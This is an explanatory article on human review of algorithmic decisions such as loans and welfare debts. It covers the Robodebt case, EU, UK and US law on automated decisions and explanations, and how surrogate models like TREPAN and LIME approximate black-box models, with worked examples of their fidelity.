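# Human review and simplified explanations of algorithmic decisions: how they work and what they cost

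## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that a computer model makes, or that relies heavily on a model's output. Banks use such models to choose who gets credit, welfare agencies to work out who qualifies for benefits, and judges to estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Employers and hospitals use them too. Many of these models are black-box models, which are too complex or too secret for a person to follow how they reach an output.

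Many laws and proposals allow such models on conditions that together form a three-part scheme. A human reviewer sees the output before it takes effect and can accept or change it. The reviewer gets an explanation of the output from a surrogate model, a simpler model that engineers fit to imitate the black box. The reviewer is also accountable for mistakes, which means having to explain and justify the decision to a body that can judge it and impose consequences.

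The human reviewer is the oldest and most common of the three. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents that call for a reviewer, 23 of them passed or proposed legislation. Green describes these policies as a compromise in which governments hope to get the accuracy and consistency of a model while keeping the discretion of an official. He thinks the compromise fails, mainly because people are bad at overseeing algorithms.

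### One loan application

Suppose a nurse applies to a bank for a $15,000 loan. The bank's model uses about two hundred facts about her to estimate a 19 per cent chance that she will default. The bank turns down anyone above 15 per cent, so the model's output is a recommendation to refuse. Nobody at the bank can trace how the model got that estimate from those facts.

The loan officer who reviews the case also sees the surrogate's output, a short list of weighted factors. The two heaviest for this applicant are her eight months in her current job and her four credit applications since the spring. The officer phones her and learns that she has been a nurse for eleven years and has just changed hospitals, and that three of the four applications were quotes for the same car. The officer grants the loan. This is an override, a reviewer's decision that departs from the algorithm's output. Letting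 the refusal stand without checking it would have been over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong output. Automation bias is the tendency that leads to over-reliance.

If the nurse stops paying, the bank's credit committee will ask the officer for reasons, and "she sounded reliable" will not do.

The list of factors is the weak point in this example. A surrogate has high fidelity if its outputs closely match those of the model it imitates, but one that agrees with the model on 92 applicants in 100 still disagrees on eight, and the nurse may be one of them. Even when the two agree, an explanation is faithful only if it gives the considerations that produced the model's output. If the black box marked the nurse down for her postcode but the list gave a different reason, the officer used the phone call to rebut something that played no part in the decision. The bank could avoid this problem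 by making the decision with an interpretable model, one simple enough for the officer to read directly without a surrogate.

In this scheme, the explanation goes to the officer, and the nurse has a say only because the officer phoned. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) wanted more than that for people with credit scores, who would have a meaningful opportunity to challenge an adverse decision when the score has put them in the wrong category.

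### How close the person stands to the decision

"Human in the loop" covers several different jobs. The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), borrows terms from the debate about military drones. A person is in the loop if the system can act only on a human command, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while someone watches and can override it. People are out of the loop if the system acts with nobody watching. At the bank, the officer who signs off each application is in the loop. A supervisor who watches automatic approvals and refusals, and occasionally stops one, is on the loop. The board made policy when it set the 15 per cent cut-off, but it will never see the nurse's file.

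Green uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction. Under institutional oversight, by contrast, an agency must justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, and win public approval before using it. The board's control is a form of institutional oversight. Selective review is a mixed arrangement in which only some cases go to a person, usually those where the model's prediction is least certain or the stakes are highest.

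The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5* defines automated decision-making to include systems that make a decision, recommend one, or automate part of the fact-finding beforehand. An official can therefore personally make and sign every decision and still depend on a number that a machine produced earlier. Danaher adds that people in the loop may be ill-equipped to second-guess a model that is beyond human understanding. Lawyers use the test of meaningful human involvement to distinguish real review from formal approval of a machine's output.

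### What automation offers and what it endangers

The savings can be large. In 2008 the law professor Danielle Citron reported in *Technological Due Process* that Texas expected its automated benefits system to let it cut 60 per cent of its eligibility workers within two years, and that Florida had cut the workforce of its children and family services department by 43 per cent after automating public benefits. Claimants don't have to travel to an office. Supporters also value consistency, since a program applies a rule the same way in every case.

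Some models also predict better than people do. Green, a critic of the policies he surveys, accepts evidence that algorithms can make policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. Danaher gives the example of tax evasion, where algorithms can search pools of financial data for connections that understaffed revenue agencies cannot spot. He also reports the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation protects minorities by leaving less room for officials' unconscious bias. Danaher does not endorse this argument, because the people who turn a task into code can write their own biases into it.

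Algorithmic decisions also carry three dangers. The most obvious is that errors go undetected. Green lists criminal justice, education, policing and welfare as fields where agencies have used algorithms with notably high error rates. Consistency makes this worse, because a faulty rule affects every case rather than only those handled by one confused official.

Human review is also meant to help people whose cases the algorithm's designers did not foresee. Officials who apply policy to individuals are supposed to treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances, and no formula fully reconciles the two duties. A model treats people consistently, but it cannot detect that a case is unusual and make an exception.

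The last danger is that nobody can be held accountable for the result. Citron found that the automated benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail of the facts and law behind each step, so claimants who appealed had little to challenge. She also found that programmers routinely changed the substance of rules while translating them into code, in effect making new policy without authority or public debate.

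### Robodebt

Australia provides the best-documented case of what can happen when an agency removes its officers from the process. A Royal Commission investigated it, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview.

For years the Department of Human Services had compared the income that welfare recipients declared with the income that employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch was a reason for an officer to investigate, not proof of a debt. In what amounted to selective review, officers took about 20,000 files a year, those with the biggest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. They read the files, contacted the recipients and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employers to supply details.

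In May 2015 the government adopted a new method as the main part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The department would act on the tax office figure unless the recipient disproved it. If the recipient did not reply, or simply confirmed the total, the system divided that total evenly over the fortnights of the period, often a whole financial year. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year and then lost her job would have earned A$13,000, an average of A$500 over 26 fortnights. For the half-year when she had no work and truthfully declared no income, the system counted her as earning A$500 a fortnight. If that was more than she could earn before her benefit fell, the system calculated a debt she did not owe. The law tied entitlement to actual fortnightly income, and government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with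 it.

The online version went into full operation in September 2016. Notices rose to 20,000 a week, as many files as officers had previously handled in a year, and in most cases the department wanted no officer involved. Its staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. The 2015 pilots had already shown that only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. By late January 2017 the department had used averaged earnings to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices did not explain how the debts had been calculated.

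The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021), which approved a class action settlement, put the debts unlawfully asserted against about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after a demand for a debt that she said he did not owe.

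The government promised refunds and paid A$112 million in the settlement. After an appeal, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. Payments will start in October 2026 at the earliest, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the money and puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is well above what the whole package was supposed to save.

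The Royal Commission called the removal of the human element from Robodebt "a key factor in the harm it did", in a passage quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. That seems right, as does the implication that there were other factors. In 2015 the department ran a version with staff in place of the online platform, and it too raised debts from unconfirmed tax data when a recipient did not respond. The rule was unlawful whoever applied it, and officers ordered to average income would have produced the same false debts, only more slowly. The slower pace would have limited the harm, because the original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken 43 years to work through at the old rate.

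Robodebt also did not use a black-box model. Its central calculation was a division that any recipient could have checked if the notice had shown it. The case is therefore strong evidence for checking and plain explanation, but it provides no evidence about surrogate models. The two recommendations on automated decisions in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) fit this reading. They call for a clear path to review, a plain-language account of the process, publication of the rules and algorithms for independent experts, and a body to audit such systems, but not for an officer to approve each decision.

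### Three aims of review

Under the old system, an officer who phoned a welfare recipient might find a wrong figure. The call also gave the recipient a chance to be heard, and it meant that an identifiable person was responsible for the outcome. Catching errors, hearing people as individuals and having someone responsible are separate aims, and a scheme can achieve one without the others. They are easy to treat as a single aim because one phone call served all three.

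A bank could catch many errors by running a second model over every refusal, without hearing from any applicant. Citron observed that hearing officers tend to presume that a computer is right, so a claimant can get a full hearing and still leave with the error uncorrected. Naming a person as responsible for the decision guarantees neither a hearing nor a correction. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) depicts isolated workers in cubicles clicking "approve", and calls this merely formal control. Each of those workers could still take the blame. Green thinks human oversight appeals to vendors and agencies partly because it lets them pass accountability down to the operator.

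Robodebt failed on all of them, though the last failure was less obvious. Recipients could contest a figure online, but they had to find payslips up to five years old, even though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. On responsibility, the Federal Court held that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but it saw little evidence that any of them knew the system was unlawful. The state paid, but checking the debts had not clearly been any individual's job.

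The distinction also matters for evidence, because an experiment that counts wrong decisions can show whether reviewers catch errors but not whether the nurse got a fair hearing.

### From control rooms to government offices

Doubts about having people supervise automatic systems predate the systems discussed here. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of industrial plants automate because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, which are watching the system and taking over when it fails. People do both poorly because their attention drifts when almost nothing goes wrong and their skills fade without practice. The operator must also judge whether the system is doing the job well, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator. A loan officer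 who spends years approving an algorithm's recommendations is in much the same position.

Citron brought the problem into public law. In the United States, due process entitles people to notice of a decision against them and an opportunity to be heard. She argued that automation formally preserves both rights but makes them ineffective in practice. An expert witness could explain a system's logic and weaken a hearing officer's trust in it. But courts weigh costs against benefits when deciding how much procedure a person is owed, and deciphering a program for one claimant looks far too expensive. Correcting the program would also benefit thousands of later claimants, but the test is poorly suited to counting them. Citron therefore proposed replacing part of the adversarial hearing with official quality control of the systems.

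Danaher asks whether rule by algorithm can be legitimate, that is, whether it can rightfully exercise authority over people. On his view, legitimacy depends partly on good outcomes and partly on a procedure that people can take part in and understand. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's opportunities to do either, and so threatens legitimacy even where outcomes improve. He calls this the threat of algocracy. On this view, citizens must be able to scrutinise the factors a tax program uses to pick out probable evaders, not just be told that it does so.

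Human review is the first remedy Danaher considers, and he gives two reasons to doubt it. First, the model may be one that no reviewer can understand. Second, even if experts can understand it, citizens and courts will have to take the experts' word, which replaces rule by algorithm with rule by a knowledgeable elite. A faithful surrogate model seems to address the first worry. It does less for the second, since the nurse would depend on the officer, and the officer on the engineers who built the surrogate. Danaher still thinks the benefits of algorithms are too great for governments to give them up, and he allows that several partial remedies together might be enough.

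*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, disputes the starting point, arguing that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads rulers to breach their obligations to the public or violate its rights. It adds that algorithms do not seem able to bear such obligations. That may be right about algorithms, but the department that sent the Robodebt letters and the bank that will refuse the nurse can both owe people reasons, whatever software they use.

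## What does the law require of the reviewer and of the explanation?

The nurse's rights against the bank depend on where she lives and, in several places, on how much the loan officer contributed to the decision. In the European Union she has strong protection against a refusal that a machine makes alone, and less if an officer played a real part in it. British law makes a similar distinction but lets machines decide alone in more cases. In the United States the bank must give her specific reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a machine made the decision, but no general federal law entitles her to a human reviewer.

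### Three kinds of rule

Green found three main kinds of wording in the 41 policies he surveyed. He searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, followed leads in academic papers and news stories, and collected documents from the makers and managers of disputed American risk assessments. He kept the documents that discussed how people should use or oversee an algorithm and sorted them by the principle each one stressed.

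Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict "solely" automated decisions. Kenya and Argentina, for example, prohibit such decisions by default, as the EU does, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but require protections for the people affected. Twelve of these laws explicitly let people request human review after a decision is made.

Another fourteen policies stress that an official must keep discretion. Canada's federal directive requires a person to make the final decision when the likely impact is high. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores reports of child neglect by the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Its human services department stresses that supervisors may disregard the score. The supreme courts of Indiana (in 2010) and Wisconsin (in 2016) allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges could still decide how much weight to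 give them.

Only seven policies call for "meaningful" human involvement. Together, they say a reviewer should have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh everything relevant to the case instead of depending on the output. Green objects that none of them gives a standard for judging whether a particular arrangement is meaningful.

These counts show roughly which wording lawmakers favour. They don't measure how common each rule is worldwide, because Green found his documents by searching, and ten of them concern American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare. He also criticises the most common wording. A restriction on solely automated decisions does nothing in courts and child welfare offices, where a person already makes the final decision. Elsewhere, an organisation can escape it by having an employee click "approve".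 The right to ask for a human afterwards puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, who may not know they have that right.

### When a score counts as the decision

Most of these laws are modeled on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

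Article 22's three exceptions let an organisation automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" leaves room for the evasion that Green describes, which regulators tried early on to prevent. In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, advised that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture". They said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gave a similar warning in its 2020 guidance, saying that Article 22 still applies to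 a decision that a human has merely rubber-stamped.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, went further in December 2023 in case C-634/21. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that sells banks scores for how likely people are to repay. After a bank turned down a woman's loan application, she asked SCHUFA for the information it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined in general terms how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it had made no decision, because the bank had.

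The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases. The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it.

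The judgment also settled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it before it protects them.

If the nurse's bank had bought its 19 per cent estimate from an agency, and its officers turned down nearly everyone above the cut-off, the agency would have made the decision, even if an officer signed every refusal. If the officers often phoned applicants above the cut-off and granted the loan, the agency could argue that the bank did not draw strongly on the score. The Court set no numerical threshold, but the bank's record of overrides would be obvious evidence of how strongly it drew on the score.

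SCHUFA therefore closes part of the loophole. It applies most clearly when one company calculates the score and another acts on it. A bank that runs its own model and has its own officer approve the output is still mainly subject to the regulators' older test, which depends on what the officer can do and actually does.

### What the explanation must convey

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people subject to decisions covered by Article 22 ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. For years lawyers disputed whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

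The Court of Justice answered this question in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, resisted giving her the details, citing trade secrecy.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet the requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The explanation is meant to let people contest a decision under Article 22, which they cannot do unless they understand how it was reached.

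A company cannot refuse to give an explanation simply by claiming trade secrecy. If it believes the explanation would reveal a protected secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation and decides how much the person may see.

The Court did not discuss surrogate models, but this ruling matters for them because its wording requires faithful explanations. A surrogate with high average fidelity can still be unfaithful in an individual case.

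The Court's suggestion about changed data is easier to satisfy. The bank could tell the nurse that if she had been in her present job for two years, it would have estimated her risk at 14 per cent and approved the loan. Engineers can check this without a surrogate by changing that one fact and running the black box again. The answer would be true of the model, but it would not tell her which of the other two hundred facts had counted against her.

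The right in Article 15 also belongs to the applicant. It does nothing to ensure that the loan officer understands the output, which is the surrogate's purpose in the three-part scheme.

### The AI Act's duties to the reviewer

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does address the reviewer. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing creditworthiness, choosing job candidates and deciding eligibility for public benefits. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

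Article 14 is mostly about design. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, reviewers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available;
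- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

Article 14 does not require a particular kind of explanation. A provider could offer a list of factors from a surrogate model, use a different explanation method, or use a model simple enough to need neither.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, here the bank. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the bank must tell them it is using the system. The bank would fail the Article 26 test if the reviewing officer had no power to grant the loan, even with a good screen. If an officer had full authority but no way to make sense of the output, that would point to a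 failure under Article 14.

Article 86 gives the applicant a further right. If a decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation, which must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so the nurse could use Article 86 even if the officer had reviewed her file carefully. But the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and an explanation of the system's role may reveal less than an explanation of the principles it applied to her.

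None of this helps reviewers much yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026 to an amending regulation with new dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as a bank's credit model, must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028. The later date matters most for medical care, where the AI is often part of a regulated device. The EU may also limit how the AI Act applies there if medical device rules already contain similar requirements for AI.

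### The proposal to loosen Article 22

Article 22 may change before the AI Act's duties begin. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data. The Commission's wording for Article 22 appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), from February. That wording would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which an organisation may make them.

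The three conditions match the present exceptions, but the proposal relaxes the one about contracts. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Today the bank would struggle to argue that automation is necessary, because it employs loan officers who could make the decision. Under the proposal, employing them would not weaken its argument.

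Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council, seemed at first to reject the idea. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wrote that the governments appeared to have dropped the change to the structure of Article 22 from their first compromise text, and welcomed this.

By May, a milder version of the change to Article 22 had returned. The draft from the Council of the EU (2026) kept the wording that a person "shall have the right not to be subject to" such decisions. It also kept the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision where the organisation relies on contract or consent. But one recital, a passage that explains how to read the law, stated that an organisation may automate a contract decision even if a human could make it.

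This change would let the bank refuse the nurse automatically and have a human review the decision only if she asked. She would then carry the burden Green warns about, because she would have to know to request a review after being refused.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. Four days later, Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament had not yet adopted a position and that the proposal had drawn more than 1,000 amendments there. Talks on a final text cannot start until Parliament has a position, and the present Article 22 remains law until an agreed change takes effect.

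### Britain's move from prohibition to safeguards

The United Kingdom has already gone further than either EU draft. It kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026.

Under the new rules, an organisation may generally use automated means alone to make significant decisions about people, as long as it has the lawful basis that any use of personal data requires. It no longer needs to fit the decision into one of the three exceptions. The stricter approach now applies mainly to decisions that use special categories of data, such as health, ethnicity or religion. For those, the organisation needs either explicit consent or a contractual or legal ground combined with a substantial public interest.

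In exchange, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. A British bank could therefore refuse the nurse without involving an officer, as long as it told her about the decision and gave her a way to challenge it.

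The new law also puts the regulators' test into statute. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. An officer who saw only the 19 per cent estimate would be hard to describe as meaningfully involved.

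The ICO issued draft guidance on automated decisions under the new regime in March 2026. Ministers have a stronger power, since Article 22D lets them make regulations specifying what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

The British reform reduces what an organisation gains from adding a token reviewer. Under the EU rule, a reviewer who passes as meaningful exempts the bank from a prohibition. In Britain, the same reviewer usually exempts it only from the duty to provide safeguards. But many more people will get a decision that no human has looked at, and will have to ask for human review if they want it.

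### The American duty to give reasons

The United States has regulated explanations of credit decisions for much longer than it has regulated reviewers. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. The lender cannot just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant missed a qualifying score.

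Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of an applicant's car counted against her, the lender has to tell her so, even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

The commentary also covers lenders that combine scoring with human judgement. If the nurse fails at the scoring stage, the bank's reasons must come from the factors scored, so the bank cannot have an officer supply a more presentable reason afterwards. If she passes and an officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed.

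These rules developed around scorecards, which award points for each fact and add them up. Under one method the commentary accepts, the bank compares an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and reports where she fell furthest short. With a scorecard, this takes simple arithmetic. In a black-box model the facts interact and there may be no separate points to compare, so the bank needs another way to work out its reasons, possibly a surrogate. The reasons must still be accurate, and a bank that passes on an unfaithful surrogate's list has given false ones.

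California has focused on the reviewer. Its privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover significant decisions in areas such as employment, housing, education, lending and health care. Businesses must notify people before using the technology and explain its logic on request. They must also let people opt out, with some exceptions, including when the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

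The regulations apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if its reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This definition of human involvement is close to the one that Green found missing in 2022. The regulations would do little for the nurse, because California's privacy act exempts much of the personal data that banks hold about their customers, but they could help her when she applies for a job.

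Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed, instead covered systems that were a substantial factor in a decision with serious consequences, so an employer or lender could not avoid it by adding a human reviewer. It entitled people who received an adverse decision to the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026 so that it could reconsider the act in its next session. The 2024 text therefore shows what its drafters wanted, but it may not match what businesses in Colorado must do.

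### The trap of adding a person

Most of these rules assume that a qualified person improves an algorithmic decision. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) calls the mistake behind many of these rules "the MABA-MABA trap". The name, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", comes from the lists that engineers have used since the 1950s to divide work between people and equipment.

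Lawmakers make a mistake when they simply add a person to do something an algorithm does badly, such as recognising an unusual case. Crootof and colleagues argue that the person and the machine form a new system with its own problems, which require separate rules.

The officer may lose their strengths after the change of job because, as Bainbridge observed, skills fade without practice. An officer who has a queue of files and a few minutes for each may also have no interview in which to notice that a story does not fit the form. Studies of how people respond to algorithmic advice are another reason for doubt.

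Lawmakers also tend to leave unclear what role the human in the loop should play. The article lists nine kinds of role, including correcting errors, taking over when the system fails, justifying the decision, treating the applicant with dignity, taking responsibility, and slowing the process down. These roles can conflict. An officer who gives the nurse twenty minutes to explain herself treats her with dignity but will get through few files, and a bank that wanted to catch errors across thousands of applications might use the time differently.

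The article uses the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The final act at least says that oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it requires deployers to train and support their reviewers. But it regulates the system and the reviewer separately. Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint someone capable of it. Neither requires anyone to measure whether the reviewer and the model together make fewer mistakes than the model alone. Likewise, a loan officer could meet California's definition by understanding the output, reading the whole file and having full authority to grant the loan, and still approve a wrong refusal.

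The article proposes regulating the whole system, as governments already do with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. That means setting rules for the design of the technology, the abilities of the people who work with it, and the organisation around them. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts the algorithm. Crootof, Kaminski and Price do not argue for or against handing decisions to machines. They write that they start from starkly different assumptions about human and algorithmic judgement, but they agree that a legislature should decide what the person in the loop is there to do.

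## How is a complex model reduced to one a person can read, and how faithful is the result?

The bank's engineers have four main ways to turn a model that uses two hundred facts into something the loan officer can read. They can fit a simple model that imitates the original for every applicant, or one that imitates it only for applicants like the nurse. They can divide her score among the facts in her file. Or they can look for the smallest change to those facts that would get her the loan. Only the first two methods produce a surrogate model. Engineers can use all four without looking inside the original model, by feeding it cases and studying its outputs.

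A reader can check each method by hand on a much smaller model. Suppose another lender considers only whether an applicant has defaulted before and whether their income is unstable. Each problem affects half of applicants, independently of the other, so the four combinations are equally common. The model predicts a 5 per cent risk of default for applicants with neither problem, 15 per cent for those with only one, and 65 per cent for those with both. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 20 per cent, so it refuses only applicants with both problems.

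In this model, the effect of one fact depends on another. A past default adds 10 points to the risk of someone with a stable income and 50 points to the risk of someone with an unstable one. This model needs no summary, but the same property makes real black boxes hard to summarise.

### One simple model for every applicant

A global surrogate is a simple model that approximates the black box across the whole population. Engineers run a large set of applicants through the black box and fit the surrogate to its outputs. They ignore whether the applicants repaid, because the surrogate is meant to predict the black box's outputs rather than repayment.

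The simplest kind is a linear rule, which gives each fact a fixed number of points and adds them up. In the small lender's case, the black box's predictions average 40 per cent for people with a past default (half get 15 and half get 65) and 10 per cent for people without one, so the rule gives a past default 30 points. Unstable income gets 30 points for the same reason. The rule must start from −5 to match the average of 25 per cent over all four types.

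| Applicant | Black box | Decision | Linear surrogate | Decision it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 5% | Approve | −5% | Approve |
| Past default only | 15% | Approve | 25% | Refuse |
| Unstable income only | 15% | Approve | 25% | Refuse |
| Both | 65% | Refuse | 55% | Refuse |

No other linear rule approximates the black box with a lower average squared error. This one is off by 10 points for every type, so its average squared error is 100. The black box's predictions have a variance of 550, so the rule explains 82 per cent of that variance and leaves 18 per cent (100/550) unexplained.

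The rule gets the decision wrong for two of the four types, despite its apparently high fidelity. Someone who guessed "approve" every time would match the black box on three. The rule would also mislead the people the lender refuses. Under the rule, a person with both problems who found steady work would drop from 55 to 25 per cent and still not get the loan, but the lender's actual model would put that person at 15 per cent and approve.

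The rule fails because it can only add, and other simple models don't have that limit. In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, described TREPAN, a program that fits a decision tree to a neural network. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. TREPAN builds one as follows:

1. It runs all the training cases through the network and labels each with the network's answer.
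2. It finds the branch of the tree with the most to gain from another question. To do this it multiplies the share of cases that reach the branch by the share of those on which tree and network disagree.
3. It chooses the question that best separates the network's answers there, after looking at no fewer than 1,000 cases. Where too few real cases reach the branch, it invents more that fit the conditions so far and has the network classify them.
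4. It closes a branch once nearly every case there gets the same answer, and stops altogether at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

An ordinary tree runs short of data near its tips, but TREPAN can invent as many cases as it needs and query the network for the answers. Its questions can also take the form "are at least *m* of these *n* conditions true?" For the small lender, the single question "does the applicant have at least two problems?" reproduces every decision.

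Craven and Shavlik define fidelity as the percentage of test cases that the tree and the network classify alike. Fidelity ranged from 85.7 per cent, on a task about DNA sequences, to 95.9 per cent, on predicting party from congressional votes. On heart disease, the network classified 84.5 per cent of patients correctly, the TREPAN tree 81.8 per cent, and a standard tree learned directly from the data 71.0 per cent. TREPAN's trees were also short, with 10 questions on a second DNA task compared with 155 for the standard method.

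These results are good, but the networks were small, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. A tree of 15 questions is much less likely to imitate a model with millions of parameters. Even the heart disease tree, with 94.1 per cent fidelity, disagreed with its network on about one patient in 17. Researchers have since found a way to give each endpoint of a tree its own calibrated fidelity estimate. A loan officer would find that estimate more useful than the average, because it shows whether the tree is dependable for cases like the one under review.

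*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* traces an influential set of four criteria for judging extracted rules to Andrews and colleagues in 1995, and fidelity is only one of them.

### A simple model for one applicant

If no readable model can imitate the black box everywhere, engineers can settle for imitating it near one applicant. The best-known method is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. For an applicant *x*, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

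L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here *f* is the black box, and πₓ is a set of weights that are large for cases similar to *x* and small for cases unlike it. L is the local error, calculated by multiplying the squared gap between *f* and *g* on each case by that case's weight and adding up the results. Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of facts that *g* uses. Without the penalty, the best *g* might use all two hundred facts and be no easier to read than the black box.

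To explain the nurse's refusal, the program would make thousands of altered copies of her file, some with a longer time in the job, others with one fewer credit application. It would run every copy through the bank's model and fit a linear rule to the results, using perhaps five facts and giving the most weight to the copies most like her real file. This procedure could have produced the officer's list of weighted factors.

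In the small lender example, a local rule corrects the global rule's wrongful refusal of the applicant with a past default and a stable income. If a case that differs from hers in one fact counts a third as much as her own, and a case that differs in both counts a ninth, the best linear rule puts her risk at 17.5 per cent, which is on the right side of the cut-off. That rule gives a past default 20 points. Weighting cases the same way around an applicant with both problems produces a different rule, in which a past default gets 40 points. The difference is reasonable because a default counts for more when income is unstable.

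LIME's objective does not determine the weight of "a third", because it does not specify how quickly the weights should fall with distance. If they do not fall at all, LIME produces the global rule again, with its 30 points for a default. If distant cases count for almost nothing, the figure for the applicant with both problems rises towards 50. Each figure is correct for its own weighting, and the officer sees only one of them. LIME also generates the altered copies at random, so two runs on the same file can produce different lists. Some copies describe people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in one job, and the black box's output for such a person may be unrelated to how it treats real people.

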